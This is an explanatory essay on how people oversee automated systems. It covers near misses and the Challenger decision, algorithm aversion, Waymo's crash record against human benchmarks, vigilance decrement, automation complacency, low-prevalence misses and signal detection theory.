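Sometimes a machine or a plan fails, but luck prevents any harm. A car might drift across the centre line when nothing is coming the other way. Such a near miss ought to be a warning, but people often count it as a success.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one. They rated the manager whose mission failed differently from both, although only luck separated the failure from the near miss.

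In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that knowing about the near misses made participants feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than it seemed, but that inference may not explain the riskier choice. If it doesn't, correcting an overseer's estimate of the failure rate might do little to change how carefully she checks.

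The same close call can also make people more careful. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" when people take it as a sign that they can withstand the danger, and "vulnerable" when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. If trees happen to save a house from a mudslide, the owner may conclude that the house is well placed or that it nearly collapsed. In Dillon's research, people who saw a near miss as resilient were less likely to prepare for the next hazard.

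Much of this evidence comes from imagined scenarios. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), for example, used them to study how people prepare for storms. Real behaviour does not always match people's responses to such scenarios. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina residents after Hurricane Bertha missed the state in 1996, and found that the unnecessary evacuations had only a minor influence on whether people left when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

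#### The Challenger launch

Organisations can get used to near misses too. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, which was not supposed to damage the rings. But from the second flight, in 1981, engineers sometimes found eroded rings when they took the boosters apart. They investigated, concluded that the ring had enough material left and that a second ring would serve as a backup, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When more damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted.

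Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually starts to treat departures from its original standard as normal because nothing terrible follows. In her account, the engineers and managers were mostly following NASA's procedures, so following the rules more strictly would not have helped. The night before the launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the evidence. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

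The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found O-ring damage on all four earlier shuttle launches with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of 20 warmer ones. Those debating the launch had looked at temperatures only for the flights with damage. Leaving out the undamaged flights hid the link between cold and damage.

A single disaster can show that investigating every anomaly is not a sufficient safeguard if each investigation moves the standard for the next one. One case is not enough to estimate how often accepting small deviations ends badly, since many organisations presumably do it and never have a famous accident.

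### Losing trust after an error

People can also react too strongly to a machine's mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five experiments. In some of them, participants and a statistical model each used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some participants first saw how the model, a human forecaster or both had performed. All then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a human's.

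People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it over the human, even if they had watched it beat the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Choosing the human cost them money, because the model was the better forecaster. People who had not seen the model's errors were more willing to use it, so a general dislike of algorithms does not explain the result well.

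Participants in the experiments saw the model make many errors in a short time, because forecasts of this kind are seldom exactly right. Failures are rarer in most oversight, where an overseer may see hundreds of correct outputs before a single failure. The experiments do not show how she would react to it.

Relying on recent experience could make the same person complacent about a machine at some times and averse to it at others. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer judges it by its last 20. About 98% of the time, those 20 cases include no failure, and she trusts the machine too much. Just after she notices a failure, she estimates a failure rate of 5%, which is 50 times too high, and she may reject good outputs or stop using the machine. Twenty cases later, the failure is no longer in her sample, and she trusts the machine again.

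An operator may remember a frightening failure for longer than recency alone would predict. Recency also can't explain why people forgive a person more readily than an algorithm for the same mistake. They may expect machines to be perfect, or think that only the person will learn from the error. An operator's sense of risk also depends on how she interprets a failure. If a coding agent deletes a folder and she restores it from a backup, she may decide that the backups work, or that she nearly lost a month of work.

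Her caution would still be badly timed. It would be highest just after a failure, when another is no more likely than usual if failures are independent. The next failure would come about 1,000 cases later on average, and by then her caution would probably have faded. Programmers similarly stay wary only briefly after an AI system's code visibly fails.

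## Does fear of automated cars match their crash record?

In a survey that the American Automobile Association (AAA) published in February 2025, 61% of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car and 13% said they would trust one. The share who were afraid rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018, soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It also rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. AAA linked this second rise to well-known crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the automation in ordinary cars, so people may fear driverless cars partly because of crashes involving partial automation.

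Drivers seem more relaxed about partial automation. In AAA's 2023 survey, about six in ten wanted it in their next car, and 22% expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. In a 2022 survey of regular users by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users and 42% of Tesla Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

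### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has by far the best-documented record. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires US companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, but not mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that only Waymo shares its mileage voluntarily, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors.

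By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash count with the number it would expect from average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its published figures, and a crash can appear in more than one row.

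| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The ranges assume that crashes are independent random events and that the human figures are exact, so they reflect chance variation but not errors in the comparison.

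Axios quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". The claim fits serious injuries, where the ratio is about 19, but the ratio for all injury crashes is only 5.6. The figure of 19 is based on only three crashes, so three more would have halved it.

The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over the car behind.

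### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and state estimates of mileage in the counties where the company operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. They can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

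They then correct for crashes that drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that police reports miss 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers divide the police-reported rate by 0.68. This raises the human benchmark from about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles to 3.8. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. The researchers don't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

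The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. If a speeding driver hits a Waymo stopped at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo, just as it would against a human driver in the same position. This avoids arguments about blame, but it means the figures don't show how often the software made a mistake.

The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

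Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not include untouched vehicles either. If a Waymo stopped abruptly and two other drivers collided as they swerved around it, that crash would be missing from the comparison.

### Independent checks

Waymo's staff have published the method in journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles and divides the crashes into 11 types. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports its main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers would have had.

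Peer reviewers can check the method, but they don't usually audit a company's mileage. In January 2026, the transport writer David Zipper argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we do not know whether they are. He quoted Henry Liu, an engineer who thought the numbers looked promising but had not seen an "unbiased, transparent analysis". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars endanger people about 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do on a wide range of measures. Quartz lists other criticisms, including that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners.

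According to Waymo, its joint study with one of those partners, the insurer Swiss Re, covered 25 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. These are liability claims, so they partly reflect fault, unlike the crash counts.

In July 2026, IIHS published a more independent study, the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, before the reporting rules excluded many trivial incidents. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that were not on public roads, were not real crashes or happened under manual control, which left 736. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name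 on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody driving.

Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million miles and had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, making Waymo's rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60–75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68–89%). The researchers relied on subjective judgements, but they did not need to guess how many crashes human drivers had failed to report. They still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures.

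Empty cars explain some of the difference in injuries. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car was carrying people. But Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

The benchmark for San Francisco is a bigger source of disagreement. Before the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury rate for human drivers is almost identical to the IIHS rate in Phoenix and very close to it in Los Angeles. But for San Francisco, Waymo's figure is about 4.6 per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. IIHS used the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs, whereas Waymo weights its figure towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but more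 than half of the 1,024 injury crashes it expects from human drivers come from the Bay Area. If we substitute the IIHS rate there, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 71%. If we also remove the correction for unreported crashes, it falls to about 57%. This last comparison is harsh on Waymo because its count still includes minor injuries that most human drivers would not report, but its cars still do much better than the benchmark.

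*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars without using mileage. The results fit Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell by more than the average. This method covers every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

A group called Impact NYC, by contrast, claimed that Waymo vehicles have a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York City's taxis and other for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong. Waymo counts three such crashes in 271 million miles, which makes the lowest plausible rate about one per 440 million miles. For the claim to hold, the New York fleet's rate would have to be even lower, yet American roads as a whole have about one death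 per 100 million miles. The claim is therefore hard to believe unless it uses a very different definition of serious injury.

### How many miles would show that the cars kill fewer people?

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage provides little evidence about them. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) makes this point about an earlier total of 96 million miles, over which an average human driver would be expected to be involved in roughly one fatal crash.

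In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car has a death rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, we need enough miles that a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

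- e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3
- n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n miles without an event, the true rate is probably below 3/n.

Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, the distance required if there are no deaths, but its record includes a death. *Data*, an Arizona news report on the company's record in Phoenix, describes a federal report of a crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because human death rates also include people who die in crashes that someone else caused. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and each further death adds roughly 140 million.

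Passing that test would show only that the cars are no worse than the national average. Kalra and Paddock estimated that if driverless cars had a death rate close to that of human drivers, it would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving to measure that rate to within 20%. Showing reliably that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. A much larger improvement would take fewer miles to detect.

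In the areas that IIHS studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes for Waymo over its 50 million miles, but at that rate average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result over the same distance.

Waymo says its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths, so it groups deaths with serious injuries. It has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results and the low number of serious injuries suggest that the cars will kill fewer people than human drivers do. But a simulation can test only the dangers its designers include, and the cars could fail in new, deadly ways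 that past crashes would not predict.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Partial automation has been on sale for a decade, but the evidence that it improves safety is weaker. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which studies insurance claims, published analyses of BMW and Nissan models. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Nissans with the system crashed less often, but this was also true on slower roads, where drivers were less likely to use it. Other features of the better-equipped cars, or the people who bought them, may explain the difference. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature, not a safety feature.

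Partially automated cars usually also have automatic emergency braking, which Waymo says cuts the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front by about half. Emergency braking acts only when a crash is close and otherwise leaves the driving to the driver. Someone who simply compares cars with and without partial automation could easily attribute the benefit of emergency braking to automated steering.

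The studies could have missed a small benefit or a small increase in danger, because insurance records show which system a car has but often not whether the driver was using it. If drivers use the system for 10% of their miles and it halves their crashes on those miles, total crashes fall by only about 5%.

Manufacturers know when their systems are on, but their comparisons have other problems. In November 2025, Tesla reported that cars using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system in North America travelled about 5.1 million miles per major collision (broadly, one severe enough to deploy an airbag), compared with a US average of about 700,000. Tesla counted crashes in which the system had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact, including those where the driver took over just before the crash.

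The national average crash rate includes many old cars without modern safety features. Tesla's advantage is much smaller when the company compares the system with its own cars under manual control. Drivers also choose when to use the system, which can greatly distort the comparison. Suppose people crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million in towns, and drive the same distance in each. They average 2.5 crashes per million miles. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are on freeways, it will average 1.3 crashes per million miles even if it makes no difference to safety. The system would appear to prevent almost half of all crashes. Separating freeways from other roads, as Tesla now does, removes some of this bias, but drivers may still take over in heavy rain or at difficult junctions.

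A driver who brakes to avoid a crash also improves the system's record. Tesla's figures therefore measure the software and an attentive driver together, and can't show how either would perform alone. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising partial automation is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. Neither problem applies to a car that needs no supervisor.

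### How safe do people want the cars to be?

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Some judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable for self-driving cars, and others judged the same levels for human drivers. The researchers compared the risks that equal shares of each group would accept, and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current traffic risk.

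Nobody has shown a hundredfold improvement, but by Waymo's figures, its cars already meet the lower standard for injury crashes. The IIHS results are less clear, because they imply that the cars are about five times as safe for injury crashes but only about three times as safe for all crashes that people would report to the police.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, reports three studies with 4,566 participants and suggests two reasons for such demands. One is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues had demonstrated with forecasts, and the other is most drivers' belief that they are better than average. A driver who thinks she is three times as safe as average will see a car that is twice as safe as average as less safe than her own driving. She may be right, but most drivers cannot be that much better than average. The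 researchers found these biases hard to overcome and doubted that advertising the cars' safety would persuade people to use them.

Survey answers may not predict behavior. eWeek reports that Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, while most drivers told AAA that self-driving cars frightened them. But the passengers chose to ride, so they were probably less afraid to begin with.

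Requiring driverless cars to meet a very high safety standard before release can lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled their introduction and found that releasing them when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for a much better version. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays the counterargument that a drug company cannot justify skipping clinical trial rules by saying that patients would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison is strongest for prototypes with no record, since nobody yet knows whether they are safer. Pedestrians also cannot easily refuse to take part in a trial on public roads.

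### Is the feared car the more dangerous one?

Waymo's driverless cars are very probably safer than the average human driver when measured by injuries on city streets, while no good evidence shows that partial automation makes people safer. Many drivers therefore seem to trust partial automation and fear the system with the better record. But we can't rank the two by crash rate, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where drivers often use partial automation. Waymo paused its own freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites.

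AAA also asked about self-driving cars in general. If a company publishes no mileage, the public has no crash rate for its cars, so someone who would not ride in one is not ignoring the statistics. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo in new cities. They add that beating human drivers does not make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

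A lower crash rate per mile does not guarantee fewer crashes. By Waymo's figures, driverless taxis would have to travel 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to cause as many injury crashes. But trips by passengers who would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home replace no human driving, so any crashes on those trips are additional. IIHS notes that more traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public.

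Crash counts can also leave out some harms. If a stopped driverless car held up an ambulance, someone could die from the delay without any collision. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

Other objections have little to do with injuries to people. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes protests in San Francisco after Waymo's cars killed animals. Jackie Fielder, a city supervisor, responded by urging state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether autonomous cars may operate in their communities. Waymo answered that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. That may be a good reason to vote for the cars, but it does not settle who should decide whether they may operate.

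## Can people keep watching a machine that rarely fails?

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited comes from wartime research on radar. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out in the 1940s to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. The operators' job looked easy, but the Royal Air Force suspected that they got worse at it the longer they watched.

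### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth imitated the job with a blank dial and a six-inch pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice as far as usual, and the participant had to press a key. A two-hour watch therefore contained 48 double jumps among about 7,200 movements. Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth.

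The vigilance decrement was quick but fairly modest, since participants still caught more than 7 in 10 jumps at the end. In Mackworth's experiments, detection recovered after participants got a telephone call mid-watch asking them to do better. It hardly fell at all among participants who were told each time whether they had caught or missed a jump, which is feedback an overseer seldom gets.

Psychologists disagree about why attention fades. Some think the work is so dull that the mind wanders, while others think watching is hard and uses up a limited supply of attention. Evidence from simulated driving favours the second view. On a 40-minute drive in a partially automated car, people noticed fewer hazards as time went on, and they did worse when they had more to monitor. If boredom were the problem, a busier task should have helped. The drivers also reported a high workload and stress.

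Participants in the clock test had nothing else to do and could expect a signal every few minutes. A pilot or plant operator usually has other work, and the machine may run for weeks without failing.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people who had other work to do while monitoring an automatic system. Their 40 participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel in several tanks, and watch some engine gauges. The automatic system also monitored the gauges and normally corrected any malfunction. When it failed to, the participant was supposed to notice and press a key.

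There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. The automation dealt with 14 of them (87.5%) at the high level of reliability and 9 (56.25%) at the low level. Reliability stayed at one level throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants using automation with variable reliability caught about 82% of its failures, while those using automation with constant reliability caught about 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. They concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent, and called this the first evidence that such complacency affects performance.

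Even if people pay more attention to a machine that fails more often, that can't fully explain the result. The 33% is an average for two groups, one with constant high reliability and one with constant low reliability. If the groups were the same size, the low-reliability group could have caught at most about 66% of failures, even if the high-reliability group caught none. That is well below the 82% caught by people whose automation varied, although the low-reliability group's automation failed more often than theirs. Perhaps the changes in reliability stopped participants from settling on a fixed opinion of the machine.

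A more reliable machine does not guarantee a safer system. The variable automation missed more malfunctions than the highly reliable version, but fewer may have got past the Machine and the person together. On average, it missed 4.5 malfunctions in ten minutes and participants caught 82% of those, so about 0.8 got past both. The highly reliable automation missed only 2, but if participants caught 33% of those, about 1.3 got past both. In the hypothetical benefits office, by contrast, better software led to fewer wrong decisions.

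When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures, regardless of how reliable the automation was. This result may explain why an earlier experiment on simulated air traffic control, in which people had no competing work, found that computer assistance did not harm detection. It also suggests that boredom was not the main problem in the three-task experiment, where the joystick and the fuel tanks needed constant attention and the gauges usually did not.

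In 1997, Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen to test whether participants had monitored poorly because they could not see the gauges well while looking at the joystick task there. The 12 participants in the new study still monitored poorly when reliability was constant and well when it varied. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later ran a similar simulation with 120 non-pilots and again found more complacency when reliability was constantly high.

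### What happens when failures are rarer still?

Automation that misses one malfunction in eight is much less reliable than anything an airline would accept. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested more realistic conditions in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, where the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Participants who also did the other two flight tasks were worse at noticing the failure than people who monitored the engines without automation. More of them noticed it when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who watched only the engine display did equally well in both periods, but people who did a simple vigilance task got worse, much as Mackworth's participants had.

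Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also used a single failure, but spread the monitoring over three sessions and varied the reliability of the system and the difficulty of the displays. Their participants flew the simulated aircraft by hand while watching the displays. Those who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less well. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) had concluded from similar work that long experience and complex displays could make people much worse at noticing unexpected states in a highly reliable system. If so, an operator with years of uneventful service could be a worse monitor than a new one.

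Experiments of this kind give each participant only one chance to catch a failure, so they need many participants to estimate precisely how often people catch one. They also can't run for months. The longest lasts only a few hours, and participants in a laboratory have reason to suspect that something will go wrong before the end.

The effect of automation also depends on how much of the job the machine does. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which is higher when the machine chooses or carries out actions than when it only gathers and analyses information. With more automation, people and machines together performed better in normal operation, and the workload usually fell. But people coped worse when the automation failed, and understood less of what was happening. These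 problems were most likely to appear once the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

That suggests a navigation system that shows the traffic on three routes should prepare a driver better for its errors than one that just picks a route. But the meta-analysis relied mostly on laboratory tasks and counted which results were statistically significant, so it gives no estimate of how many more failures people miss at each step. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later tested licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and did not find the predicted trade-off. Professional training, teamwork and well-rehearsed procedures may give operators protection that students doing laboratory tasks on a personal computer lack.

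### People miss targets because they are rare

Unlike someone watching gauges, a reviewer has to look at every case, but rarity affects her too. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool, a task meant to resemble screening luggage for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

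The tools were just as easy to see when they were rare, but participants who seldom found one became much quicker to decide that an image was empty, and often moved on too soon to find a tool that was there.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the finger. After pressing the "no" key dozens of times, a participant may press it again just before noticing the tool. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe also let people correct their answers, but used more realistic images of luggage. People still missed many of the rare targets, so slips probably explain more of the errors in easy searches than in hard ones.

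The effect also occurs among specialists at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. They knew the session was a test, which may have made them more careful, but the difference is similar to the one found in the laboratory.

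### How rarity changes the best decision

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons a person might miss a fault. She may be unable to tell a faulty case from a sound one, or she may notice something odd but want more evidence before raising the alarm. Her ability to tell the cases apart is called sensitivity (d′), and the amount of evidence she requires is called her criterion (c).

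Suppose each case gives a reviewer a level of suspicion, x. For sound cases, x follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty cases, the curve has the same shape but an average of d′. If d′ is 2, faulty cases usually look more suspicious, but the curves overlap, so some sound cases look more suspicious than some faulty ones. The reviewer flags a case when x is above a threshold, c.

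The best criterion depends on the share of cases that are faulty, p. If missing a fault is exactly as bad as flagging a sound case, we can find the criterion that leads to the fewest mistakes as follows:

- A suspicion of x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one.
- The reviewer should flag the case if this ratio is greater than the odds against a fault, (1 − p)/p.
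- Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′.
- She then catches a share Φ(d′ − c) of the faults and wrongly flags a share Φ(−c) of the sound cases, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

When half the cases are faulty, the odds against a fault are 1 to 1, and their logarithm is 0. The best criterion is therefore c = 2/2 + 0 = 1, and the reviewer catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the faults. When 1% of the cases are faulty, the odds against a fault are 99 to 1, so c = 1 + ln(99)/2 ≈ 3.30. She then catches Φ(−1.30), or about 10%, of the faults, although her eyesight, skill and effort are the same.

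For example, a suspicion level of 2, which is average for a faulty case, is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one. If the odds were 99 to 1 against a fault before she looked, they are still about 13 to 1 against afterwards, so she is usually right to let the case through.

But missing a fault is often much worse than raising a false alarm. If it is k times as bad, the reviewer should divide the odds in the formula by k. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, of which 100 are faulty.

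| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best criterion | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.30 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 times as high | 1.80 | 58 | 356 |
| 99 times as high | 1.00 | 84 | 1,571 |

When misses and false alarms count equally, the reviewer makes 95 mistakes (90 misses and 5 false alarms), barely fewer than the 100 she would make by approving everything without looking. Telling her that misses matter more makes her catch more faults, but she also stops hundreds of sound cases, and her employer has to accept the delay. Making faults easier to recognise avoids much of this delay. If d′ rises from 2 to 3, she catches about 49% of the faults with only about 12 false alarms, even when both kinds of mistake count equally.

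When targets become rare, people usually move their criterion in the direction the formula recommends, but not as far. They also have to learn from experience how rare the faults are, which is difficult when the machine seldom fails. But Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that the low-prevalence effect came mainly from a stricter criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity.

The vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over a long watch, has more than one cause. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani reported in 2021 that people on a long watch became more reluctant to report a signal, less able to distinguish it from the background, and more likely to have lapses in which they did not respond to the evidence at all. A break could reduce the lapses, but a well-rested reviewer who knows that 99% of the cases are sound would still be reluctant to report a problem.

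### The dispute over "complacency"

If missing most rare faults can be the best strategy, a low catch rate doesn't prove that an overseer was careless. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued similarly in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that someone watching several displays can look at only one at a time, and so will miss some brief failures even with the best possible schedule. To show that she is complacent, a researcher must work out how often she should look at each display, then show that she looks less often. Moray and Inagaki pointed out that experiments which measured only detection had not done this.

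A simple model shows how the best schedule changes with reliability. Suppose each check takes an operator 6 seconds away from other work, and each minute that a fault goes unnoticed adds 2 minutes of repairs. She checks every T minutes, and a fault occurs every M minutes on average and lasts until she notices it. It will therefore go unnoticed for about T/2 minutes. In seconds of work lost per minute:

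- checking costs 6/T;
- late discovery costs 120 × (T/2)/M = 60T/M;
- the total is lowest when these are equal, which gives T = √(M/10).

The operator should check every 2 minutes if a fault occurs every 40 minutes, and every 20 minutes if a fault occurs every 4,000 minutes. With the longer interval, the average fault will go unnoticed for 10 minutes instead of 1. An investigator might see that delay and call her complacent, although she is following the best schedule. Under the model, she would be complacent if she checked the second machine only every 200 minutes, because it fails a hundredth as often but still needs a tenth as many checks.

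The standard for efficient monitoring depends on the assumptions behind it. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modeled a flight simulation with one automated task and found that the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. By this standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. Another explanation is that participants were still learning how to divide their attention among several tasks.

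Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected to the concept of complacency itself. They argued that the term replaces one label with another without breaking the problem into parts that anyone can measure. They also thought no evidence could refute it, and that people applied it to situations far removed from the original experiments. An accident report might say that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, when the only evidence of his complacency is that he missed the warning. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to study what people do and guess less about their states of mind.

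Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey answered the critics in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They accepted that complacency has to be judged against a standard, and defined it as monitoring an automated system less often than some standard or optimal rate, with a visible effect on performance. They argued that when manual tasks compete with an automated one, people shift attention to the manual tasks, and if nothing goes wrong they have no reason to shift it back. This explains why participants in the 1993 experiments monitored well when the gauges were their only task, which would be surprising if complacency were simply laziness.

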